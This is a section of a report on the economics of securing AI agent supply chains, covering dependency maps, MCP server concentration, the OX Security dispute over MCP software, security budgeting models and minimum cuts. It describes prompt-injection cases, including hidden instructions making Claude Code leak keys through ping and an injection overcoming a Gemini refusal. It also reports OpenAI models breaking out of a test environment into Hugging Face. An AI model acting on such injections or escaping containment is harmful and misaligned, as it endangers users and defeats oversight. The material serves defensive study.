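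The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares. Four hosts with 25% each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one host has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. A monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about two in the second.

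### A map of published relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, released November 2026) applied these measures to the AI industry. The study began with 36 companies that provide large models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI. For every month since November 2022, the researchers' software searched Google for each company's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read each page twice and recorded which organisations had a relationship, along with its type and direction.

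The dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, mostly companies. For most of their analysis, the researchers used a filtered version with 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random records against the original pages and found that 45 were right in every detail checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could no longer check. The recorded links seem mostly accurate, but this check can't measure how many relationships the software missed.

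These are the five best-connected organisations. The last column counts only links where one organisation supplies another, not investments, partnerships or other ties.

| Organisation | Degree | PageRank | Betweenness | Two-step reach | Two-step reach, supply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.0436 | 0.163 | 1,773 | 1,019 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.0437 | 0.120 | 1,817 | 1,017 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.0339 | 0.115 | 1,737 | 952 |
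| OpenAI | 981 | 0.0508 | 0.086 | 1,569 | 852 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.0409 | 0.071 | 1,598 | 924 |

Google leads by degree, OpenAI by PageRank and NVIDIA by two-step reach. PageRank gives an organisation a high score if links point to it from other high-scoring organisations. Here the links run from supplier to customer and from investor to company, so the usual form of PageRank can give a company a high score for having important suppliers and backers. That makes it a poor guide to how many firms would suffer if the company failed.

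NVIDIA leads in reach, but it is practically tied with Google and Amazon (1,018) in the last column, which is more useful for security.

The choice of starting companies probably affects the rankings more than any of this. The 15 best-connected organisations are all among the 36 companies whose names the software searched for. TSMC, a chipmaker that was not on that list, is missing from the top 15 but comes first on SpringRank, which places suppliers above their customers. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is densest around large model providers.

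They also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for parts of the network. It was 0.054 for computing and hardware, equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28. Each company's "share" here is its share of published relationships, counted month by month, rather than its market share or a measure of technical reliance. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI have a recorded link in all 48 months, but a package that every agent loads daily is not counted if nobody writes about it. The researchers expect that an index based on revenue would show more concentration than these low values.

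Concentration is reportedly rising, but the measures of it conflict. The best-connected tenth of companies have a growing share of the links. However, the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same level of concentration has also grown, which points to a more even spread.

For an individual firm, the dataset is probably most useful for looking up its suppliers' suppliers. According to one record, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. If the invented firm bought a backup model service from IBM in case OpenAI had an outage, the same outage might stop both services. The arrangement may have changed since the source article was published, so the firm should ask IBM whether it still applies.

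### The networks behind remote MCP servers

Companies rarely announce where an MCP server runs, so someone has to measure it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, September 2026) did this for a small sample.

The sample had 179 remote servers from two public directories. It included all 29 in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers. The Smithery servers were the 50 most popular, 50 from the middle of the popularity ranking and 50 from much further down. Only 76 of the 179 accepted a connection, 20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery. The rest timed out or returned errors, so many directory entries apparently don't point to a working server.

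Sohail then looked up which network each working server's address belonged to:

| Network provider | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 | 85.5% |
| Google Cloud | 3 | 3.9% |
| Amazon Web Services | 3 | 3.9% |
| A network identified only by number | 3 | 3.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 1 | 1.3% |
| Another network identified only by number | 1 | 1.3% |

The index for these shares is 0.736, almost three times Sohail's threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market. Cloudflare is not among the 15 best-connected organisations on Cen and colleagues' map, so a firm relying on published relationships could easily overlook it.

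However, the sampling inflates the index, because Smithery supplied most of the sample and its 56 servers share one internet domain. If all 56 are behind Cloudflare, as seems likely, then Cloudflare has nine of the other 20, and the index for those 20 is only 0.275. That is still above the threshold, but 20 servers are too few to show how concentrated the whole market is.

A server with a Cloudflare address may not run on Cloudflare's machines, because Cloudflare also relays traffic to servers elsewhere. A Cloudflare outage could cut off the server whether Cloudflare hosts it or only relays its traffic. The invented firm should therefore check which network a backup tool uses before paying for it, since two tools from different suppliers could fail together if they share a network.

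Sohail also tested whether an outsider could list each server's tools without logging in:

| Result | Hosted by Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Required a login | 53 | 10 |
| Listed its tools to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 |

Smithery's platform handles logins for the servers it hosts, so developers don't have to set them up. Only half of the servers hosted elsewhere required a login. The platform probably explains much of the difference, but careful developers may also be more likely to choose Smithery. One round of measurements can't separate the two explanations.

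The login also keeps out security scanners. A scanner has to read a tool's description to check it for hidden instructions, and these servers ask for a login before they send it, so Sohail could not inspect 63 of the 76 servers. A login requirement stops strangers from calling the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools are safe for customers who log in.

The scanner found nothing suspicious on the seven open servers, which averaged about seven tools each and all used encrypted connections. With so few servers, the true share with poisoned descriptions could still be as high as about 35%. Sohail had also planned to train a model to predict unsafe servers from their directory entries and basic connection data, but all seven servers had the same result, so there were no unsafe examples to train it on.

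Login requirements mainly hinder independent researchers who want to check hundreds of servers. A customer with an account can log in and scan the tool descriptions before connecting an agent, but every customer has to repeat the same work. Sohail suggests a public log to which developers would submit signed copies of their tool descriptions. Anyone could inspect the log, and a customer could compare it with what the server sends after login. The log would let people share the work of inspection, but nobody has tested it, and it would miss changes to a server's code.

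The paper dates the measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner, so their exact date is unclear. The shares may have changed since they were measured.

### The dispute over MCP's official software

Besides companies that customers can contact, such as Cloudflare and Smithery, many agents share the official software development kits for MCP, which developers build into their own products. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that these kits have a critical flaw in their design.

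The claim concerns MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent. The agent's program starts each of these servers by running a command from its settings. The official software runs that command even if the command doesn't start an MCP server. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run other programs on that machine.

OX Security reports that the affected software has more than 150 million downloads and that up to 200,000 servers may be vulnerable. Those figures are better evidence of how widely people use the software than of how many systems an outsider could enter, because an attacker still needs a way to change the settings. The company's tests are stronger evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and placed a test entry in nine of eleven MCP directories.

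Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software connects its agent framework to MCP, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. The OX researchers replied, according to ITPro, that "developers are not security engineers" and can't all be expected to find the problem themselves.

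The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's documents are consistent with Anthropic's position. The project's *Security Policy* warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can already run code once someone starts it. Its *Security Best Practices* requires programs with one-click setup for local servers to show the user the full command and get approval before running it. It also recommends isolating the servers.

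Anthropic's answer works best for a developer who adds a server on their own laptop and can read the command first. It works badly for a website that lets visitors enter MCP settings, because the person giving permission may be the attacker. Several of the flaws that OX Security lists are of this kind. OX Security also reports that in the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user, which would give the user no chance to refuse. It says the other coding tools it names, including Cursor and Claude Code, required some user interaction.

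The dispute is also about who should make the fixes. OX Security made more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects fixed. Of the ten flaws in its published table, three had a patch, six were only reported, and one had a warning. A change in the official software could have protected many of these projects at once, although it might have broken products that depend on the current behaviour.

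flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, describes four changes that OX proposed. Two were blocking risky programs by default and making developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command could include changing inputs. The evidence for blocking programs is mixed, because OX itself got around one product's list of allowed commands. The switch looks like the better compromise. It would leave ordinary local use alone and alert the developer of a public website to the danger.

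Until something like this exists, the invented firm should record on its map who can edit the MCP settings of each program it runs. If customers or other outsiders can, the firm should remove their access before worrying about the download figures.

### Hugging Face as a shared host

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other organisations upload and download. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face's production systems.

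The people who used Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to prevent the breach. Some probably had no contract with Hugging Face and may not have known they relied on it, since a program can download a model automatically. Once the news came out, each user had to work out which files they had downloaded, when, and whether those files were still the ones their publishers had uploaded. A firm whose map recorded the version, hash and download date of each model could start checking immediately. Other firms would have to reconstruct that history or wait for Hugging Face's investigation.

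The quoted reports don't mention tampering with any hosted model, so the breach is evidence of how many organisations one host can expose, but not that any were harmed. A firm can reduce its exposure by storing its own copy of each model it uses, which would also keep its agents working if the host goes down.

Some rankings would barely show this kind of dependence. Hugging Face has a two-step reach of 942 in the supply links that Cen and colleagues recorded, but it ranks near the bottom on SpringRank for models. It both receives models from many organisations and supplies models, so SpringRank places it between its suppliers and its customers. A firm that looked only for the suppliers furthest upstream could miss it.

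### Who should pay?

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a shared responsibility and describes five roles:

| Role | What the Forum expects |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how people will use their models, and work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers, who offer agents to users | Isolate agents, narrow their permissions, monitor them and keep logs |
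| Providers of tools and harnesses | No specific task |
| Outside parties that agents deal with, such as merchants | Possibly detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Decide what an agent may do, and withdraw permission when necessary |

The empty role matters most here because many shared components come from providers of tools and harnesses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that guidance should match what each party controls, which implies that the provider should fix a flaw in a shared tool. But the Forum doesn't discuss money, and a volunteer who controls a package may lack the time or funds to secure it.

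A company that charges for its service can pass the cost of better security on to its customers. If a host with 10,000 customers needed an extra $200,000 a year, it could add $20 to each annual bill. But if customers couldn't tell that the extra money improved security, they might switch to a cheaper, less secure rival. Independent tests would help them compare hosts, which is another reason to make login-protected servers easier to inspect.

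For official MCP software, Anthropic and the other companies whose products depend on it could bear the cost. The project already has a way to share some of the work. Under the Model Context Protocol's policy, when the maintainers of one official kit receive a report of a flaw, they also check the other kits for it, so that all the maintainers can release their fixes together. This saves customers from finding each copy of a flaw separately, but the project excludes behaviour it considers intentional, as in the OX dispute.

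No one bills the users of the free date package from the start of this section, so they would need another way to pool money. Each could pledge $20 on condition that enough others do the same. Each would expect to save $250, but any one firm would do better by keeping its $20 and letting the others pay. The pledges therefore need a deadline and a minimum total, and everyone gets their money back if the total isn't reached in time.

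A very large user might pay the whole cost itself. A company that stood to lose $50 million from the same compromise would save an expected $250,000 a year, more than the $200,000 cost. This may help explain why large technology companies fund some open-source security work. Google and Microsoft provided the first money for Alpha-Omega, which the Open Source Security Foundation launched in 2022 to improve the security of critical open-source software. The German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund the same year, using public money to support open-source software that many others depend on.

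A similar fund for agents would need more than a concentration index to choose its projects. Cloudflare's failure would affect many agents, but Cloudflare is a large company that can pay for its own security. An extra $200,000 would probably do much more for the security of a package with one unpaid maintainer. The fund should look for components whose failure would cause large total losses across their users, and which have a weakness that money could fix and no owner likely to fix it otherwise.

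To find the suppliers that many firms share, the fund would need to know what firms use. Members could submit the package lists from their agents' bills of materials, with the firms' names removed, and the fund could count how often each package appears. It would also have to protect the combined list, because an attacker could use it to pick the package that would give access to the most firms at once.

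## How should a limited security budget be divided?

The invented firm expects to lose more through its gateway than through any other component, but the next dollar may prevent more loss if spent elsewhere. A critical component can be expensive to protect, or the available protections may barely reduce its risk. The firm has to estimate how much each protection would reduce its expected annual loss and compare that reduction with the protection's cost.

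Suppose the firm has $100,000 to spend next year and six protections to choose from. The figures are illustrative, and each cost and saving covers one year.

| Protection | Cost | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions for ticket search | $10,000 | $120,000 | $12.00 |
| Narrower permissions for the code-repository server | $15,000 | $90,000 | $6.00 |
| Isolation for the gateway | $40,000 | $130,000 | $3.25 |
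| Limits on email recipients | $20,000 | $60,000 | $3.00 |
| Tighter control of the platform's credentials | $60,000 | $120,000 | $2.00 |
| Monitoring of the payments ledger | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0.60 |

If the firm works down this list, it can afford the first four protections, which together cost $85,000 and avoid $400,000 in expected losses. If it instead protected the two components with the highest expected losses, the gateway and the platform, it would spend the whole $100,000 and avoid only $250,000.

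Securing the platform's credentials would still be worthwhile, since spending $60,000 would avoid $120,000 in losses. The firm has only $15,000 left, so its security team has a strong case for requesting another $45,000. Monitoring the ledger would cost more than it saves, so the team has no good case for requesting money for that.

Working down the list doesn't always give the best result, because the firm can't buy half a protection. If it followed the list with $125,000, it would buy the same four and have $40,000 left, too little for either of the others. Replacing the email limits with the platform protection would use the whole budget and avoid $460,000. Six options have only 64 combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

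Managers may ask for these figures as return on security investment, which *An Overview of Economic Approaches to Information Security Management* (Su, 2006) lists among the measures that industry uses. It is usually the loss avoided minus the cost, divided by the cost. The return is 1,100% for ticket search and −40% for the ledger, and the options rank in the same order.

### Protections that overlap

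The firm can add up the savings only if each protection reduces a different loss. Suppose the change to ticket search also halves the expected loss from the email server, from $120,000 to $60,000, because an attacker who tricks the support agent by email can then steal fewer old tickets. If limiting recipients prevents half of the remaining loss, it saves $30,000 instead of $60,000.

The same four protections then avoid $430,000:

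| Protection | Loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Ticket search, including its effect on email | $180,000 |
| Code-repository server | $90,000 |
| Gateway | $130,000 |
| Email recipient limits, applied to what remains | $30,000 |

An analyst who kept the original $60,000 estimate for the email limits would get a total of $460,000, which counts $30,000 twice. The email limits now avoid only $1.50 in losses per dollar spent, less than the platform protection does. To avoid such errors, the firm can choose one protection, recalculate what the others would save, and then choose the next.

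### How much to spend on one component

Some protections come in larger or smaller amounts, such as hours of staff time spent reviewing gateway updates. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out when a firm should stop adding to this kind of spending. Their model uses these variables, with illustrative values that match the gateway's expected annual loss:

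| Symbol | Meaning | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Loss if a breach occurs | $6.5 million |
| t | Probability that someone attempts a breach | 0.2 |
| v | Vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more | 0.2 |
| L | Potential loss, t × λ | $1.3 million |
| vL | Expected loss if the firm spends nothing more | $260,000 |
| z | Extra spending on security | To be decided |
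| S(z, v) | Probability that an attempt succeeds after the firm spends z | Falls from 0.2 as z rises |

S(z, v) is the breach function. The benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss, [v − S(z, v)] × L, and the net benefit is that amount minus z. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the breach function:

- If attempts can never succeed, they still can't succeed after the firm spends more.
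- If the firm spends nothing more, the probability stays at v.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. With enough money, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes.

The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would avoid only one dollar of expected loss. The stopping point depends on the shape of the breach function, and Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves. One is v/(αz + 1)^β and the other is v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much security the money buys. For both families, they proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. (The number e is about 2.718.)

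The 1/e figure is easiest to derive from the second family, where each dollar removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. The last dollar spent avoids exactly one dollar of loss when spending, z, equals ln(k × vL)/k. Dividing this best spending level by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(x)/x, where x = k × vL. This share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

For the gateway, 37% of $260,000 is about $96,000. This is a ceiling, and the best amount may be much lower. Suppose the firm knows only that $40,000 would halve the gateway's risk. A curve from either family can fit that estimate, but the two curves lead to different budgets:

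| | First family, with β = 1 | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending | $62,000 | $87,000 |
| Share of expected loss | 24% | 33% |
| Loss avoided | $158,000 | $202,000 |

On the first curve, raising spending by $22,000, from $40,000 to $62,000, would avoid another $28,000 in losses. That is worth doing if money is plentiful. With only $100,000 for everything, the firm should buy the email limits first, because they would avoid more than twice as much for $20,000.

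Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to invest. In an example from the second family, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10%, because there is little risk to remove. It should also spend nothing above about 70%, because each dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. They illustrate high vulnerability with a planned sale of a business unit that so many people know about that monitoring them all would cost too much.

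### Exceptions to the 37% limit

The limit applies only if the firm can spend in small steps without any new fixed costs, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. If better gateway security required $30,000 of set-up work, the share of expected loss that the firm might sensibly spend would rise by about 12 percentage points. The model also assumes a single threat and a firm that cares only about average losses. A firm that could not survive a $6 million loss from its ledger might reasonably pay for monitoring that costs more than it saves on average.

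Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed that it does not in his 2006 paper *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. He used curves of the form v(1 − z/b)^k, where the risk falls to zero when spending z reaches b. The best spending can then be as high as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss, which is 44% when k is 3 and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. The original assumptions don't allow the risk to reach zero, but Willemson explains how to change the end of the curve to satisfy them without changing the result.

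When k is between 1 and 2, the curve's second derivative is not continuous, which breaks one technical requirement. Willemson considers this requirement unnecessary, and without it the best amount to spend can come arbitrarily close to 100% of the expected loss.

In a simpler case, the invented firm could eliminate the gateway's entire $260,000 expected loss for $200,000, and no cheaper protection would reduce it. The firm should pay, even though $200,000 is 77% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions don't cover a single large purchase like this, but removing a dependency often requires one.

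Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, credit Baryshnikov with showing in 2012 that whether the limit holds depends on log convexity. Roughly, each extra dollar must remove at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves have this property. Willemson's curves do not, because the last dollars remove all the remaining risk.

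Little evidence shows which curve fits real protections. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the second family, but the study compared it only with the first, so another curve might have fitted better. The second family also implies that if every attack succeeds before any money is spent, no amount of spending helps, and Willemson thinks this cannot describe a real threat. The $96,000 figure is therefore a reason to question a larger proposal for the gateway, but not enough on its own to reject it.

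The limit also leaves out losses to people outside the firm. Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension of the model that includes them. If a breach costs outsiders at least 172% of what it costs the firm, the most the firm should spend for society as a whole can exceed the firm's entire expected loss. The firm has little reason to spend that much voluntarily, for the same reason that shared suppliers often lack funds.

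Krutilla and colleagues' contribution is to treat security as equipment that lasts several years. Suppose the gateway follows the first curve, its protections lose a quarter of their value each year, and the firm's money could earn 5% elsewhere. Under their formula, the firm should keep about $146,000 worth of protection in place, which would cost about $37,000 a year to maintain. A firm that compared the full $146,000 with one year's expected loss would wrongly conclude that it was overspending.

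### The cheapest set of links to cut

An attacker may have several routes to the same target, and blocking one can achieve nothing if another is just as easy. Suppose the invented firm has no payment checks yet and wants to stop strangers' text from influencing payments. That text can go from the inbox to the finance agent and then to the ledger. It can also reach the finance agent through tickets, the support agent and the staff wiki.

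Cutting any link costs something, because staff have to do work that an agent was doing. These yearly costs are illustrative:

| Link | Cost of cutting it |
|---|---|
| Inbox to finance agent | $25,000 |
| Tickets to support agent | $70,000 |
| Support agent to wiki | $2,000 |
| Wiki to finance agent | $6,000 |
| Finance agent to ledger | $40,000 |

The firm could block both routes for $27,000 by cutting the link from the inbox to the finance agent and the one from the support agent to the wiki. Cutting the last link, which both routes use, would also work but would cost $40,000. The cheaper pair is the minimum cut, the cheapest set of links whose removal leaves no route to the target.

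To check that no cheaper cut exists, imagine that each link is a water pipe with one unit of capacity for every $1,000 of its cost. The inbox route can carry 25 units and the wiki route 2, so 27 units can reach the ledger. Any cut that stops the flow must remove at least 27 units of capacity and therefore cost at least $27,000. The largest possible flow always equals the cost of the minimum cut, and software can calculate it quickly for large maps.

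The firm would miss this solution if it judged each protection on its own. If attackers can easily switch routes, cutting only the wiki link or only the inbox link would prevent almost no loss. The firm should list such a pair of protections in its budget as a single option.

The calculation gets much harder when one protection blocks several steps or an attack needs several conditions at once. Jha, Sheyner and Wing studied this version of the problem in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), using graphs that show every sequence of steps that leads an intruder to a goal. They generated the graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. Their example network had two computers behind a firewall, and the intruder could use four kinds of attack step to try to gain full control of the computer that ran a database.

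Jha and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of security measures that would block every attack. They proved that this is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to choose as few items as possible so that each of several lists contains at least one of them. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set, so Jha and colleagues offered a greedy method, which builds a set one choice at a time, and proved a limit on how much larger that set can be than the smallest one.

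The smallest set may not be the cheapest, and a cheap measure may still inconvenience people. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) accounts for both price and inconvenience. It assigns each link a probability of exploitation, and each protection a price, a level of inconvenience and an effect on those probabilities. Its tool, CySecTool, lists combinations of protections that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Managers can then decide how much inconvenience they will accept.

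With agents, analysts may not be able to list every route. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that the number of dangerous chains may be infinite. Its approximation is to choose a fixed place to cut for each type of content:

- **Configuration files with high authority:** block the change when someone tries to write it.
- **Ordinary working files:** allow changes, but keep suspect files away from a model with powerful tools.
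- **Agent memory:** store untrusted entries, but load only restricted ones with little authority automatically.
- **Outside text that an agent must read:** let the agent read it, then take away high-risk abilities.

An optimal cut can also be obvious. *PACE* (2026), a method for controlling agents' tool calls, calculates the cheapest way to keep untrusted data from influencing a call. For calls that the model chooses, the answer is almost always to block the call itself, which a firm could do without the calculation. The method is more useful for a map like the one above, where the best place to cut is several steps from the payment.

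### Attackers who change target

The budget table does not account for attackers who switch targets. An attacker who finds ticket search closed might try the email server instead, and larger losses from email attacks would then offset some of the $120,000 that the firm expected to save.

For each protection, the firm can calculate what share of the saving attackers would have to undo for the purchase to lose money. The ticket-search change would break even if they undid 92% of its saving. The figure is 83% for the code repository, 69% for the gateway, 67% for the email limits and 50% for the platform. When nobody knows how attackers will respond, the safest purchases are therefore the protections that save the most relative to their cost.

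The best plan could still change if attackers shift to targets left unprotected. The first four protections don't change the platform's credentials. If they made attackers twice as likely to break into the platform, its expected loss would rise by $200,000 and the net saving would fall from $400,000 to $200,000, less than the $250,000 from protecting the gateway and platform. However, protecting only the gateway and platform leaves ticket search open to anyone who can write a ticket, so attackers could shift there and reduce that plan's saving too.

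Attackers will probably move most often between routes that need similar skills. Someone who hides instructions in tickets can easily try the same text in an email, but may not know how to break into a hosting platform. The firm should therefore budget for routes that need similar skills together.

If attackers can test every route and pick the easiest, the firm's security depends on its weakest route. Suppose an attack on customer records succeeds 20% of the time through tickets and 15% of the time through email. Reducing the ticket figure to 5% lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 5 percentage points, from 20% to 15%, because the attacker will switch to email. Further spending on tickets is wasted until the firm improves email as well.

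The gain would be the full 15 points against an attacker who knows only about tickets. A firm facing many careless attackers can therefore protect routes one at a time, starting with the cheapest, but one facing a patient attacker should bring the easiest routes down to about the same level.

Krutilla and colleagues describe how Farrow and Szanton divide a limited budget among several sites when protecting one site shifts attacks to the others. Farrow and Szanton also account for the inconvenience of security and the possibility that some sites are harder to protect. The basic rule is still to spend where the next dollar does the most good, but the firm has to subtract the harm each purchase causes elsewhere.

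A firm may also need to spend more when attackers respond to its defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends Gordon and Loeb's model with an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. The defender may then do best by spending as much as the entire loss from a breach, and spending based on the original model is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. A small change in vulnerability can also shift the best response from spending heavily to spending nothing, so a firm that adjusts last year's budget by a few percent could miss the point where its plan should change.

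More attacks don't always justify more spending. *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006) models firms and intruders competing for the firms' assets. A firm invests in security technology when the return it requires from that technology is higher than the average level of attack, or when formal rules make it invest. If attacks are heavy enough, a firm that is free to choose may give up protecting an asset. For the invented firm, this could mean taking the finance agent offline, which also removes the risk.

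### Removing, limiting, replacing and monitoring

A firm can reduce the risk from a dependency in four ways. For the invented firm's email server, which has an expected annual loss of $120,000, they might compare like this in the first year (all figures are illustrative):

| Option | Cost | Loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the server, so staff handle all email | $300,000 | $120,000 | −$180,000 |
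| Limit who the agents can write to | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Replace it with a server from a safer supplier | $45,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Monitor it for unusual messages | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |

**Removing** a dependency eliminates all of its risk, including the risk of attacks nobody has thought of, and the benefit lasts without upkeep. But it also means losing the work the dependency was doing, which is far too great a loss for the email server but almost no loss for the forgotten translation tool. Removing part of a dependency, such as the finance agent's permission to send email, can also involve little loss.

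**Limiting** a dependency keeps most of its usefulness and reduces what an attacker can do with it. The firm doesn't need to predict how the attacker will get in. For example, a limit on recipients works against both a hidden instruction and a malicious update. The benefit depends on how much unnecessary access the agent had, so a firm that has already narrowed the agent's permissions will gain less.

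**Replacing** a component swaps a known risk for one the firm may know less about. In this example, the change pays for itself in one year only if the new server cuts the yearly probability of compromise from 4% to below 2.5%. Few buyers could prove that a new supplier meets that standard. Replacement makes more sense when the current component no longer receives security fixes, or when a single payment will bring savings for years.

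**Monitoring** leaves the attacker's route open, so it saves money only if someone can act on an alert before the attacker does damage. The attacker who copied Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes, so an alert staff read the next morning would not have stopped the copying. Monitoring also costs money every year. The $30,000 in the table is based on the assumption that staff catch half of the attacks in time to prevent half of the loss from each.

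Automatic containment could make an alert more valuable. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces which agents have used faulty data and then calculates a minimum cut while the agents are still running. It weights each cut mainly by the healthy work that would be stopped, and considers only cuts that it predicts it can make before the harmful action happens.

In one test, a home assistant that controlled a lamp read a bad schedule entry, while a separate agent that hadn't read the schedule controlled two other devices. When the alert came late, seven faulty lamp commands had typically already gone through and 13 more were on the way. Blocking the schedule at its source stopped none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command stopped them but also stopped the other agent. Airlock removed only the assistant's permission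 to control the lamp, which stopped the 13 commands and left the other agent working.

That cut still let an average of 32.6 answers based on the bad data reach users in each run, because Zhan and colleagues had marked device commands as protected and answers as unprotected. Airlock's simpler setting, which pauses every affected agent, stopped all of these answers. A firm that uses a minimum cut to plan a budget or respond to an alert has to list everything it wants to protect first, because the calculation gives anything left off the list a value of zero.

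## When is a dependency map a poor guide to spending?

A firm that spends according to a map leaves its low-ranked components weakly protected. If one of them is ranked too low, an attacker may get in through it. The firm could instead give every agent the same strong protections.

### The case for protecting every agent

The best argument for uniform protection comes from older work on securing computers. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, examine 11 real attacks on agents and identify the long-standing security principles that each one violated. Three of these principles could apply to every agent:

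- **Least privilege:** the agent has only the access it needs for its current task.
- **Complete mediation:** something checks every action the agent takes, with no exceptions.
- **Information-flow control:** rules limit where data can go after the agent has read it. For example, a coding agent may need a secret key to upload finished software. An access rule can only allow or refuse the key, but a flow rule can let the agent use the key for that upload and nothing else.

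All 11 attacks involved a failure to control the flow of information, and six also involved unnecessary privileges. In one attack, instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, on an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. A defender ranking commands by danger would probably have put ping near the bottom.

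Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that an agent's software should treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. The protections should hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Not every attack applied to every agent, because some agents lacked the relevant feature. Five of the 16 attacks tested sandboxing, a form of isolation.

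| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Successful sandboxing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Very small program, tested with its sandbox on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was meant to stop. But reading another user's data and sending messages to people outside the conversation succeeded against all four agents, none of which had any protection against either attack. A firm that had bought only the best sandbox would still have been exposed to both, which supports using several protections on every agent.

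The choice of model also mattered. The main test used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, while successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six. Pirch and colleagues did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the new model, and a simple prompt injection overcame one refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A better model may therefore stop careless attackers, but a firm should not rely on it to stop patient ones.

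### What uniform protection still requires

The invented firm would hardly need to rank its six protections if it could afford them all. Together they would cost $195,000, nearly twice its $100,000 budget (these figures are illustrative). Monitoring the payments ledger was the only one that cost more than it saved, so buying all six would leave the firm just $20,000 worse off than buying the other five.

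Ranking matters much more when money is short. If the firm started with ledger monitoring and gateway isolation because those projects were ready first, it would spend $90,000 and avoid $160,000 in expected losses. The four protections at the top of its ranked list would cost $85,000 and avoid $400,000. The order matters even for a firm that intends to protect everything, because it determines how much the firm loses before the work is finished.

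The same principle can also require different settings for different tasks. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues' review, a user asks an agent to comment on a bug report, then to summarise it. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, while the second requires only permission to read. Someone has to work out the right permissions for each task, often from a single sentence. Results are promising where people can define permissions in advance. The review cites tests in which Progent, a system that restricts tool calls, reduced attack success from 41.2% to 2.2%.

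Information-flow control is harder. A program can label data as private or untrusted, but nobody can yet tell which of a model's inputs affected a particular sentence in its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output gets every label. If the support agent reads a customer's email and her private record, its reply is labelled both untrusted and private. A rule against sending private data outside the firm would then block the reply, even though the customer is entitled to read it.

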